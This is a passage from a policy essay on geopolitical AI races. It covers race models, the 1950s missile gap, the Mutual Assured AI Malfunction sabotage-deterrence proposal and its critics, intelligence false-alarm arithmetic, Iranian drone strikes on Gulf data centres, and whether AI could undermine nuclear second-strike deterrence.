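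Tan argues that the RAND model describes a choice made before the race starts, whereas his describes the final stage, when each side already assumes the other will accelerate. Governments may well think this way near the end, but few have evidence that would justify 96 per cent confidence about a rival's next step. The greater danger is that officials who lack evidence will assume the worst.

A state that thinks its rival is more careless has a further reason to hurry. In the first example, if it believes the rival's AGI would be 60 per cent likely to fail instead of 50, it expects to lose 60 by waiting. Each state can believe the other is more careless, and the worse they think a disaster would be, the more each will want to build AGI first.

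Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while the rival is still far from AGI. When the rival is about to reach AGI, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a state that learns this may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Would a faster, more visible race be safer?

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster, more transparent race would be safer. The models give some support to Kreps's position on transparency, because a state that can see its rival holding back has more reason to hold back too, but they give less support to her position on speed.

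The faster AI progresses, the more a rival's models can improve before a government observes them. The length of task that AI can complete more than doubles in four months at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. If it doubled once a year, it would grow by only about a quarter in that time. A government that learns about its rival's models four months late would therefore know much less in the faster race. Kreps's proposal would work only if a shorter race also shortened the delay, and companies that develop models faster don't necessarily reveal them sooner.

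A slower race gives states more time to act on false alarms, as Kreps fears, but also more time to improve their intelligence about each other. The case for slowing down is therefore stronger if they expect to learn something during the delay.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that deep uncertainty makes it irrational to bet on victory. In the RAND model, this argument supports setting x close to one half, which weakens the reason to accelerate.

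Uncertainty about the size of the prize weakens Drexler's argument. With x at 0.2 and B at 20, a country that expects the winner to receive 50 gains 9 by accelerating alone. If it also sees a 10 per cent chance that the prize is 1,000, the average prize rises to 145 and the gain to 37.5. A government can therefore know very little about AI and still race in case the prize is enormous. Drexler's argument is most persuasive to a government that doubts its chances of winning and takes seriously what it could lose if the race goes wrong.

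### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly feared that it was falling behind the Soviet Union in a "missile gap". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a similar rocket. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

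American U-2 spy planes photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended in May 1960 after the Soviets shot one down. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year claiming that the United States was falling behind. From August 1960, Corona satellites photographed much larger areas. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. Historians now usually put the true number of operational missiles at four, at a time when the United States already had dozens.

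The early years fit the models in which a state fears that it is behind. Soviet secrecy and boasting led many officials and politicians in Washington to overestimate Soviet missile strength. The later build-up is harder to explain with those models, because a state that discovers it is far ahead should, according to Emery and colleagues, compete less. Kennedy's government sped up its Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes early in 1961 and continued the build-up after it learned that the United States was ahead. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines that could carry 656 Polaris missiles.

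Domestic politics explains part of this, since Kennedy had promised a stronger defence and the Air Force wanted far more missiles than it got. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in a 1967 speech that Washington had also prepared for what the Soviets could build because it didn't know what they planned to build. With better information, he said, the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

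The comparison with AI is imperfect. Building missiles faster didn't require the kind of safety cuts found in models of AI races, and submarines probably made a surprise attack less tempting because they were hard to destroy. Corona satellites also settled the Soviet missile count in about a year, whereas nobody can measure AI capability by satellite. But even if Washington could measure China's best model exactly, it would still face McNamara's problem, because it would have to guess what the next model could do.

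## Can threats of sabotage deter an AI project that is hard to see?

A state that can't persuade its rival to slow down might threaten to stop the rival's project by force. Hendrycks and colleagues built Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on that threat. They think great powers are already moving towards such a standoff, and that governments should try to make it stable. The argument has four steps:

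1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, could dominate all other states. If it lost control of the system, other states would be in danger too.
2. Rivals will watch for such a project and see it coming.
3. They can disable it, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres.
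4. Every state knows this, so none makes a bid for dominance.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated the odds for a similar argument in which the United States leads and China makes the threats. He thinks it 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months. If they would, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, and raising each by ten points would change the result to 39 per cent, while lowering each by ten would change it to 15.

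A six-month delay would be nearly as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models, so China could almost catch up without destroying the American programme. This makes the third step easier to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the best AI needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Delaney replies that a determined developer might move into hardened sites or spread its training over many places, though he accepts that this would delay the developer and cost it money.

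### Prevention instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, and a government will usually know whether a nuclear weapon has hit its territory. Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a project before it is finished. The state has to predict what the project will become, often when the developers don't know. Mistakes about a rival's progress therefore matter much more than they do under nuclear deterrence.

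In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM can match nuclear deterrence, partly because the victim of sabotage may not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on punishment, because developers who expect a project to fail have less reason to start it, whoever causes the failure.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but it is a poor way to send a warning. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. At first the damage looked like ordinary faults, so Iran could not take it as a warning. Large training runs also break down often without any sabotage, as Meta's did every three hours. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, limited attacks to show a rival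 that it has crossed a line, but this can work only if the rival recognises the attack and has some idea why it happened.

Uncertainty could also help the saboteur. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or just claim that it had. The developer might search, find nothing and still not trust its model with military work.

### Four obstacles to seeing a rival's progress

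MAIM's second step, that rivals will see a dangerous project coming, has drawn the most detailed criticism. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold described four obstacles to detection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and they also answer some of his specific points.

Hardware is the easiest thing to watch but a poor guide to capability. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. They might then order sabotage and provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to reduce such errors through regular talks, inspections and other forms of verification. That would probably help, but it needs the rival's cooperation. They say that minimal forms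 of MAIM need no new treaties. Under those forms, however, a state would have to rely most on chip counts and satellite pictures.

Arnold fears that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give AI systems months or years to get from fully automated research to superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. A rival has less of that time if its information arrives late. With a four-month delay, it would have eight months to confirm the finding, decide and act if the process took a year, but only one month if the process took five. Delaney points out that very slow progress would undermine MAIM too, since the leader might never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

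AI development is spread across many laboratories, some with several sites, so an intelligence service has many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories in the United States working on advanced models. He thinks China can watch American projects more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, because American companies guard their secrets badly. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer to the problem of many sites is the size of the necessary hardware. Outsiders can find the very largest data centres, but a cluster small enough to hide could still train a leading model, so a state that watched only the largest sites might miss an important project.

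**Spying can itself cause escalation.** Intelligence officers who break into a laboratory to judge its progress can also steal its methods. Each side therefore has reason to tighten its secrecy, which leaves the other knowing less and more tempted to spy. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it, even when the stakes are low. Under MAIM, however, the victim has more to fear from an intruder. Engineers who find foreign software inside a training cluster can't easily tell whether it was put there to monitor the work or to sabotage it.

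Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply is also only partly convincing. States would misjudge each other without MAIM, but a government that has prepared its sabotage tools and announced when it will use them can act on a mistake faster, and will find it embarrassing to do nothing after an alarm. Whether MAIM leads to fewer mistaken attacks depends on whether governments adopt the talks and inspections along with the threats.

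### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose an intelligence agency suspects 1,000 projects, and 50 of them (5 per cent) are real bids for superintelligence. Its warning system catches 40 of the real ones (80 per cent) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10 per cent). The agency raises 135 alarms, and about 30 per cent of them are right. It also misses ten real projects.

No agency will have 1,000 such cases, but the same proportions give the odds for a single case. The table shows how those odds change with the quality of the intelligence and how common real projects are.

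| Suspected projects that are real | Real projects caught | Other projects wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 95% | 30% | 14% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |

Catching every real project barely raises the share of alarms that are correct, because most alarms come from the much larger number of harmless projects. Cutting false alarms helps far more. If an agency wants nine alarms in ten to be correct when 5 per cent of suspected projects are real, it can wrongly flag only about one harmless project in 200. But an agency that fears missing a real project will tend to lower its standard of proof. In the third row, an agency that does this misses fewer real projects, but six alarms in seven are false.

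Waiting for a second source before acting would help if the two sources made their mistakes independently. With the original figures, a project that both sources flagged would be real 77 per cent of the time, though the agency would miss 36 per cent of real projects instead of 20. But both sources may make the same mistake. In Arnold's example, customs data and satellite images would both show a huge purchase of chips, but not that Beijing wanted them for a cloud service.

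Repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm. If an agency reviews a harmless project every three months, and each review has an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 57 per cent.

How sure a state needs to be that a project is real depends on how it plans to attack. In the earlier example of a strike on suspicion, an attack was worthwhile only if the project was more than one-third likely to be real. An alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time falls just short of that. But if a quiet cyberattack works equally well and has a fifth of the downside for the attacker, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. A state could then reasonably act on the alarms in the fifth row of the table, even though more than nine in ten of its victims would be innocent. Each cyberattack is less likely than a bombing to start a war, but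 a state has reason to use cyberattacks far more often.

All these figures are invented, and a real agency would have trouble finding better ones. Engineers can test a missile-warning radar by launching a missile. But no state has ever built a superintelligence, so an agency has no past cases from which to estimate what share of real projects its methods would catch, or how common such projects are.

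### Would the threat change a rival's choice?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave the programme up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, losing its whole AI programme leaves it with 0, and its rival's sabotage stops 80 per cent of real projects. Carrying on is then worth 20 on average, while giving up the whole programme is worth 0. The state will carry on unless it expects an attack to do considerable damage beyond the loss of the programme.

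The threat of sabotage works better if a state can give up the dangerous part of its AI work and keep the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. A state that stayed below that line could keep its commercial AI. If keeping it is worth 30 and racing is worth 20, the state does better by holding back.

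However, false alarms reduce the value of restraint. If the rival mistakenly destroys the AI programme of one restrained state in ten, restraint is worth 27 on average. If it destroys one in three, restraint is worth 20, and the state gains nothing by holding back. Poor detection also weakens the threat. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the rival has to stop more than 73 per cent of real projects to make racing worth less than restraint.

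The warning system that catches 80 per cent of real projects and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other cases would therefore deter in this example, even though seven in ten of its alarms are false. A state deciding whether to race compares its chance of being attacked if it races with its chance if it doesn't, and that comparison doesn't depend on how rare real projects are. But if the threat works, real projects become rarer and a larger share of the alarms are false. If the share of real projects fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, only 7 per cent of alarms would be correct. A government that knew this might hesitate to act on an alarm, and its rival might then stop believing the threat.

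Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. They say the state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it hardened its sites and refused all talks, rivals would learn that it was hostile. This last inference seems weak, because a peaceful state also has good reasons to protect its data centres against criminals and spies. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout plan would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt for the sake of stability.

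Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is also unilateral and coercive, and that sabotage is self-defence. Their answer is reasonable if the target really is seeking dominance, but it does not justify wrecking a cloud service by mistake.

### Where is the line?

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three of them are that the unwanted action can't happen without crossing a red line, that others can monitor the line, and that the deterring state can explain it clearly.

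An intelligence recursion would be hard to monitor, even though the idea is fairly clear. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and its share may grow for years without an obvious point when people stop mattering. Delaney expects that a leader might exploit this by increasing its computing power and the size of its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a crisis. An observer outside the building would also struggle to tell whether a person or a program had chosen the next experiment.

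Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed exact red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody has defined what counts as sufficiently destructive. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which can't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft but probably behaves more cautiously because of the risk.

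These examples are better evidence that deterrence can work when a threshold is vague than when crossing it is hard to detect. Everyone would notice if the American grid went down, and radar can track an aircraft. With AI, a rival may be unsure both where the threshold is and whether anyone has crossed it. The lack of a successful attack on the grid is also only weak evidence of deterrence, since America's rivals may have had other reasons for restraint.

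The leader would also have to believe the threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might think it was bluffing again. China could show it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and escalating. Delaney's next steps are covert sabotage, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes, and finally nuclear explosions high above the United States that would damage electronics across the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Escalating gradually gives both sides time to negotiate, but it also gives the leader time to protect its data centres before the more damaging attacks.

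### The temptation to strike early

Under MAIM, a government has to worry about its rival's fears as well as its own. Arnold describes how each side might reason: if they think we are close to superintelligence, they will attack, so we should attack first. A government could reason this way even without a dangerous project, as long as it believed its rival thought it had one. If Beijing wrongly concluded that the United States was close to superintelligence, and American spies found out, Washington could have a reason to act.

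Striking first helps only if it makes the other side's attack less likely to succeed. Bombing a rival's data centres doesn't remove its missiles or its hackers, and it gives the rival a strong motive to use them. The pressure to strike first is greater in cyber operations, because a hidden way into a network is useless once the owner finds and closes it. A state with secret access to a rival's training cluster may feel that it has to use it before that happens. Rehman and colleagues warn that governments may attack too early on poor intelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this danger is real.

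Some of the measures meant to keep MAIM stable carry risks. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American dash for superintelligence should not want companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see the work and sabotage it without missiles. But the same weaknesses would let a rival steal the model, and a state that is behind may find theft more attractive than sabotage. Someone who prefers the American dash should want the opposite measures, including hardened sites and a firm promise to retaliate. A government can't follow both sets of advice, and mixing them might send its rival confusing signals.

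### Washington discusses strikes

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, treats such attacks as an option for the United States. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it on 27 August 2026. Its premise is that AGI is imminent or already exists. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, but Stokes declines in the report to judge whether or when it will arrive.

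Stokes writes that if China were ahead, the United States could try to infiltrate or hack Chinese AGI systems, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer China's technology and setting up diplomatic channels with Beijing to discuss AI.

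Stokes considers what Washington would need to know before acting. The report recommends a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best systems, and an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he wants agencies including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to begin assessing what intelligence would justify aggressive action. Settling this before a crisis is sensible, because officials in a crisis will be under pressure to accept whatever evidence they have. But the recommendation also shows that this work is at an early stage, since a government can't make a precise threat until it knows what would lead it to act.

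The hardest part of deterrence may be setting the threshold for sabotage. Stokes accepts that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend sabotage in principle, consider "AGI" too vague a threshold to shape what a rival expects. Stokes also argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If he is right, the harm a strike could prevent is smaller and less certain, so Washington would need stronger evidence before launching one.

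RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that gives some idea of how officials might cope. Participants faced a Chinese crash programme to build AGI while an American company asked their government for help. They had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, including those behind the Chinese timetable and those in the company's request. The company's expertise was useful, but it stood to gain if participants believed its claims.

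### How China's state media responded

Global Times, the Chinese state-run newspaper, responded in September with an editorial that called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and warned that the world's digital order would collapse if any state could call another's supercomputers, chip factories or power grids a strategic threat. Some American critics were just as blunt, including William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who called striking data centres over how someone might use them in future the height of recklessness.

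The editorial reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately think or plan, since a state newspaper would condemn such a proposal in any case. It says that China will not let the "fantasy" succeed, but not how China would stop it. But the editorial shows how easily a proposal can look like policy from abroad. The newspaper stresses that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, helped found CNAS, and that the think tank has long advised the government. If Chinese officials read the report in the same way, they may already be planning for American strikes that no American government has threatened.

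Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand the danger. Attitudes to nuclear deterrence changed in the same way, though the idea would have sounded absurd in 1930. The Chinese reaction suggests attitudes haven't changed yet. A state that attacked a data centre now could not count on its rival to see the attack as limited self-defence.

### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

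By the time Stokes published his report, a state had already attacked data centres in a war. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* says that two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region went offline, and cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

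Customers' services are meant to keep running if one group of data centres fails, but many could not withstand the loss of two at once. Amazon expected a long recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that the drone strikes disrupted banks and payment platforms. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets.

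The attacks are good evidence for part of MAIM's third step, because a state much weaker than the United States damaged several data centres with drones. Data centres are large, expensive and impossible to move, and they depend on power, water and cables that an attacker can also hit. Vogt and Kollars expect the risk to grow as companies concentrate more of their computing in a few enormous sites.

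Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres are much weaker evidence that sabotage could stop a leading AI project. The data centres provided cloud services to ordinary customers, and Iran was not trying to prevent anyone from building a more powerful model. Amazon's other sites kept working, and any developer can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere. The attacks also provide little evidence about whether threats of sabotage deter, because nobody had told Amazon to stop a particular project and then checked whether it did.

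Iran was already at war, and it hit sites in two countries that have no nuclear weapons. The most important American and Chinese data centres are on their own soil, where Vogt and Kollars think they are somewhat protected from all but the most aggressive attacks. An adversary would have to get past stronger defences and accept the risk of nuclear escalation. Delaney thinks an attack on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In such a war, an attacker might not wait for proof that a data centre was close to producing superintelligence, and might need to know only where it was, as Iran did.

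## Does uncertainty about AI weaken nuclear deterrence or strengthen it?

The risk of nuclear war protects American and Chinese data centres only while each country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The threat of a second strike deters because a state that destroys most of its rival's weapons may still lose its own cities to the surviving weapons. A state doesn't need to match its rival's strength to deter it. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States.

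To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to know where all the rival's weapons were at the same moment and whether its own weapons would destroy them. It would also have to know how fast the rival could launch, whether the rival's commanders could fire without orders from the capital, and how many surviving missiles its own defences could stop. Small mistakes matter because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours.

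### How sure would an attacker have to be?

Suppose a rival has 50 submarines and missile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If success or failure against one target doesn't change the odds for the others, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent. The table gives the result for other numbers.

| Chance of destroying each target | All 10 | All 50 | All 200 |
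|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 50, the attacker would need a 99.98 per cent chance against each.

A 39 per cent chance that at least one target survives and fires back should be enough to deter the attacker. But the same estimate means the defender has a 61 per cent chance of losing its whole arsenal, which might frighten it into preparing to fire first.

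Independence is a strong assumption, because the attacker uses the same software, sensors and intelligence against many targets. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that its targeting software has an undiscovered flaw, such as a tendency to mistake one kind of decoy for a real launcher, and that the flaw would reduce the chance of destroying each target to 80 per cent. The chance of destroying every target falls only from 61 to 54 per cent, but the chance that five or more survive rises from about one in 7,000 to about one in ten. An attacker that estimated its odds by multiplying its test results together would badly underestimate the risk of disaster.

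A flaw shared by the defender's weapons would have the opposite effect. If all 50 depended on the same radio link, an attacker who blocked it could disable them all, and the figure of 61 per cent would be too low. States therefore gain from having weapons with little in common. The United States, for example, keeps missiles in silos, on submarines and on bombers.

### What AI could do for an attacker

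Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that states have been unable to carry out a disarming strike mainly because it costs too much. An attacker has to stop the rival from launching when it detects incoming missiles, find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. A state with a large lead in AI could then work on several of these problems at once.

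Russia and China both have mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry nuclear missiles. AI can search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts. Speed matters because the area an attacker has to hit grows with the square of the time between the last sighting and the missile's arrival. If a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and the missile arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, ignoring roads and hills. If the missile arrives after 10 minutes, the area is about 310 square kilometres. The defender can make the area four times as large by doubling the launcher's speed.

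An attacker might also break into the networks that carry warnings and launch orders. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike, and also the hardest to assess. Even a temporary failure could give the attacker time to find more weapons. But the attacker can't test its malware on the real network, because the rival might take the test for the start of an attack. It has to test on a model instead, and the model's accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about a network the rival keeps secret.

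Missile defence would allow the attacker to miss a few targets. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that the present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If the United States fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage only 11 missiles, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. Pimpale imagines adding thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

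Whether this is affordable depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side building missiles wins easily. He then supposes that AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the cost of an interceptor down to that of a missile. The defender would also still need several interceptors for each missile unless the interceptors became more accurate.

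Even a tenfold reduction may be optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale argues that costs could fall further, because production also includes a lot of office work and suppliers' prices would fall too. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand. Larger savings are therefore possible, but no company has yet shown that it can achieve them across a whole weapons programme.

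Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack would be a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and most submarines in port. The attacker would then have to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in about 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which Pimpale thinks would make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

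Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare. A rival would probably notice construction on this scale but might not understand its purpose. He suggests that an attacker could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre in space.

### Can AI find submarines?

Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. Pimpale describes three ways to improve the search. Radar satellites might detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, lasers might reveal one as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow it after detection.

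A modest improvement in underwater sensors would still leave a navy needing thousands of them to cover a large area of ocean, but a breakthrough could make the task manageable. Suppose a sensor can detect a submarine 10 kilometres away and the navy wants to cover 10 million square kilometres. It would need at least 32,000 sensors. If AI doubled the range by separating faint sounds from background noise, the navy would need about 8,000. If the range grew tenfold, about 320 would be enough.

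Pruet and colleagues compare the service life of the Columbia-class submarines with a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing research, which would depend on breakthroughs of this kind. They say that no existing institution is prepared for a century of military science every decade. Their example is most convincing as a warning about timing, because a navy designs a submarine to serve for decades and can't easily change its hull, while a rival can keep replacing its own sensors.

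Specialists who have studied the known technologies are much less worried. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that none poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. Only the use of AI to process sounds from passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offers a real improvement in detection, and it is incremental. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that a navy can use the same sensors and drones to protect its submarines. Russia and China keep theirs fairly close to home, where they are easier to protect.

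These findings can't cover discoveries nobody has thought of, so they don't refute the scenario of Pruet and colleagues. But a navy would still have to build thousands of sensors, keep them powered and place some in waters the rival controls. The rival could try to confuse the sensors by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that states worried about transparent oceans could move their submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

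Submarines were easier to find from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says the tracking was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

### Fearon's case for the defender

Fearon doubts that AI could free a state from the danger of nuclear retaliation, largely because a disarming strike would be so complicated. Such a strike has thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. An AI system could run simulations, but they would depend on assumptions about the rival's forces, and nobody could check its forecast before the war. A president would have to risk the country's cities on that forecast without any record of how accurate such forecasts had been.

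The defender also has simple countermeasures. If a general chooses where to send a launcher by tossing a coin in private, the attacker can't predict the choice, however much intelligence it gathers. Decoys use up the attacker's weapons. If the attacker has enough warheads to hit 100 targets but can't tell 50 real launchers from 150 decoys, it will miss 25 of the real launchers on average.

Fearon recommends protecting command systems from hackers by isolating them from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. This would help but wouldn't protect them completely, since the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. Even destroying the command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to strike back if an attack has destroyed the country.

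Fearon argues that even perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a determined state from delivering a bomb another way, such as by smuggling it into a port. He declines to argue against scenarios that give AI unlimited powers. He has no answer to an AI that could control generals' minds, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems.

Fear of being hacked can discourage a state from attacking. A state that suspects a rival has penetrated its systems can't be sure that its own weapons will work, and when something fails, it can't tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. Like the hidden flaw in the example of 50 targets, this doubt applies to the whole operation at once. Fearon makes the same point about complex military operations in general and calls such doubt a possible "mild force for peace" if both sides share it to a similar degree. It would be much less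 reassuring if only one state could remove intruders from its own networks and also disable its rival's networks.

Fearon and Pimpale disagree most about time. Defenders can build decoys and netting quickly, but new submarines take many years, and Pimpale thinks a state with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next. Lalwani accepts that a very fast AI takeoff could change her view. For now Fearon has the stronger case, because the attacker needs every part of its plan to work while the defender needs only a few weapons to survive, and small improvements in AI don't remove that advantage.

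### More data and more deception

Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that more sensors and better computers often do not make weapons harder to hide. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, explains two of his reasons. Some of the data will be false, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore. If the data used to check that theory are also unreliable, collecting more may not help.

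The other reason is that combining data can take too much computing. Suppose two sensors each detect ten objects and an analyst wants to know which detections are of the same object. There are about 3.6 million ways to match them, and a third sensor with ten detections raises the number to about 13 trillion. Good software doesn't have to try every combination, and Lin notes that the problem is hopeless only in the worst cases. In easier cases an approximate answer may be good enough. But the defender will try to create the worst case, and an approximate list of targets might leave out a submarine.

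AI can also help a state hide its nuclear forces. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, describe "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception automatically. One AI system can produce fake sensor signals while another tries to spot them, and both improve through practice. A state could then add convincing false launchers to the picture its rival sees, or make the whole picture meaningless. The hiding side has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its tricks against them, while the searching side has to work from noisy and possibly false data.

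If Geist is right, AI could protect second-strike forces by making an attacker less certain of finding them. But a government with a secure arsenal might still not know how secure it is. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", because each side will know that the other may be hiding something.

### What a frightened state might do

A state reacts to how vulnerable it fears it is, and it may overestimate the danger. The World Economic Forum (2018) quoted Geist as warning that new AI capabilities might make people quicker to fire because they think they will lose if they hesitate. Pimpale agrees that governments could begin to react before anyone has built the weapons he describes.

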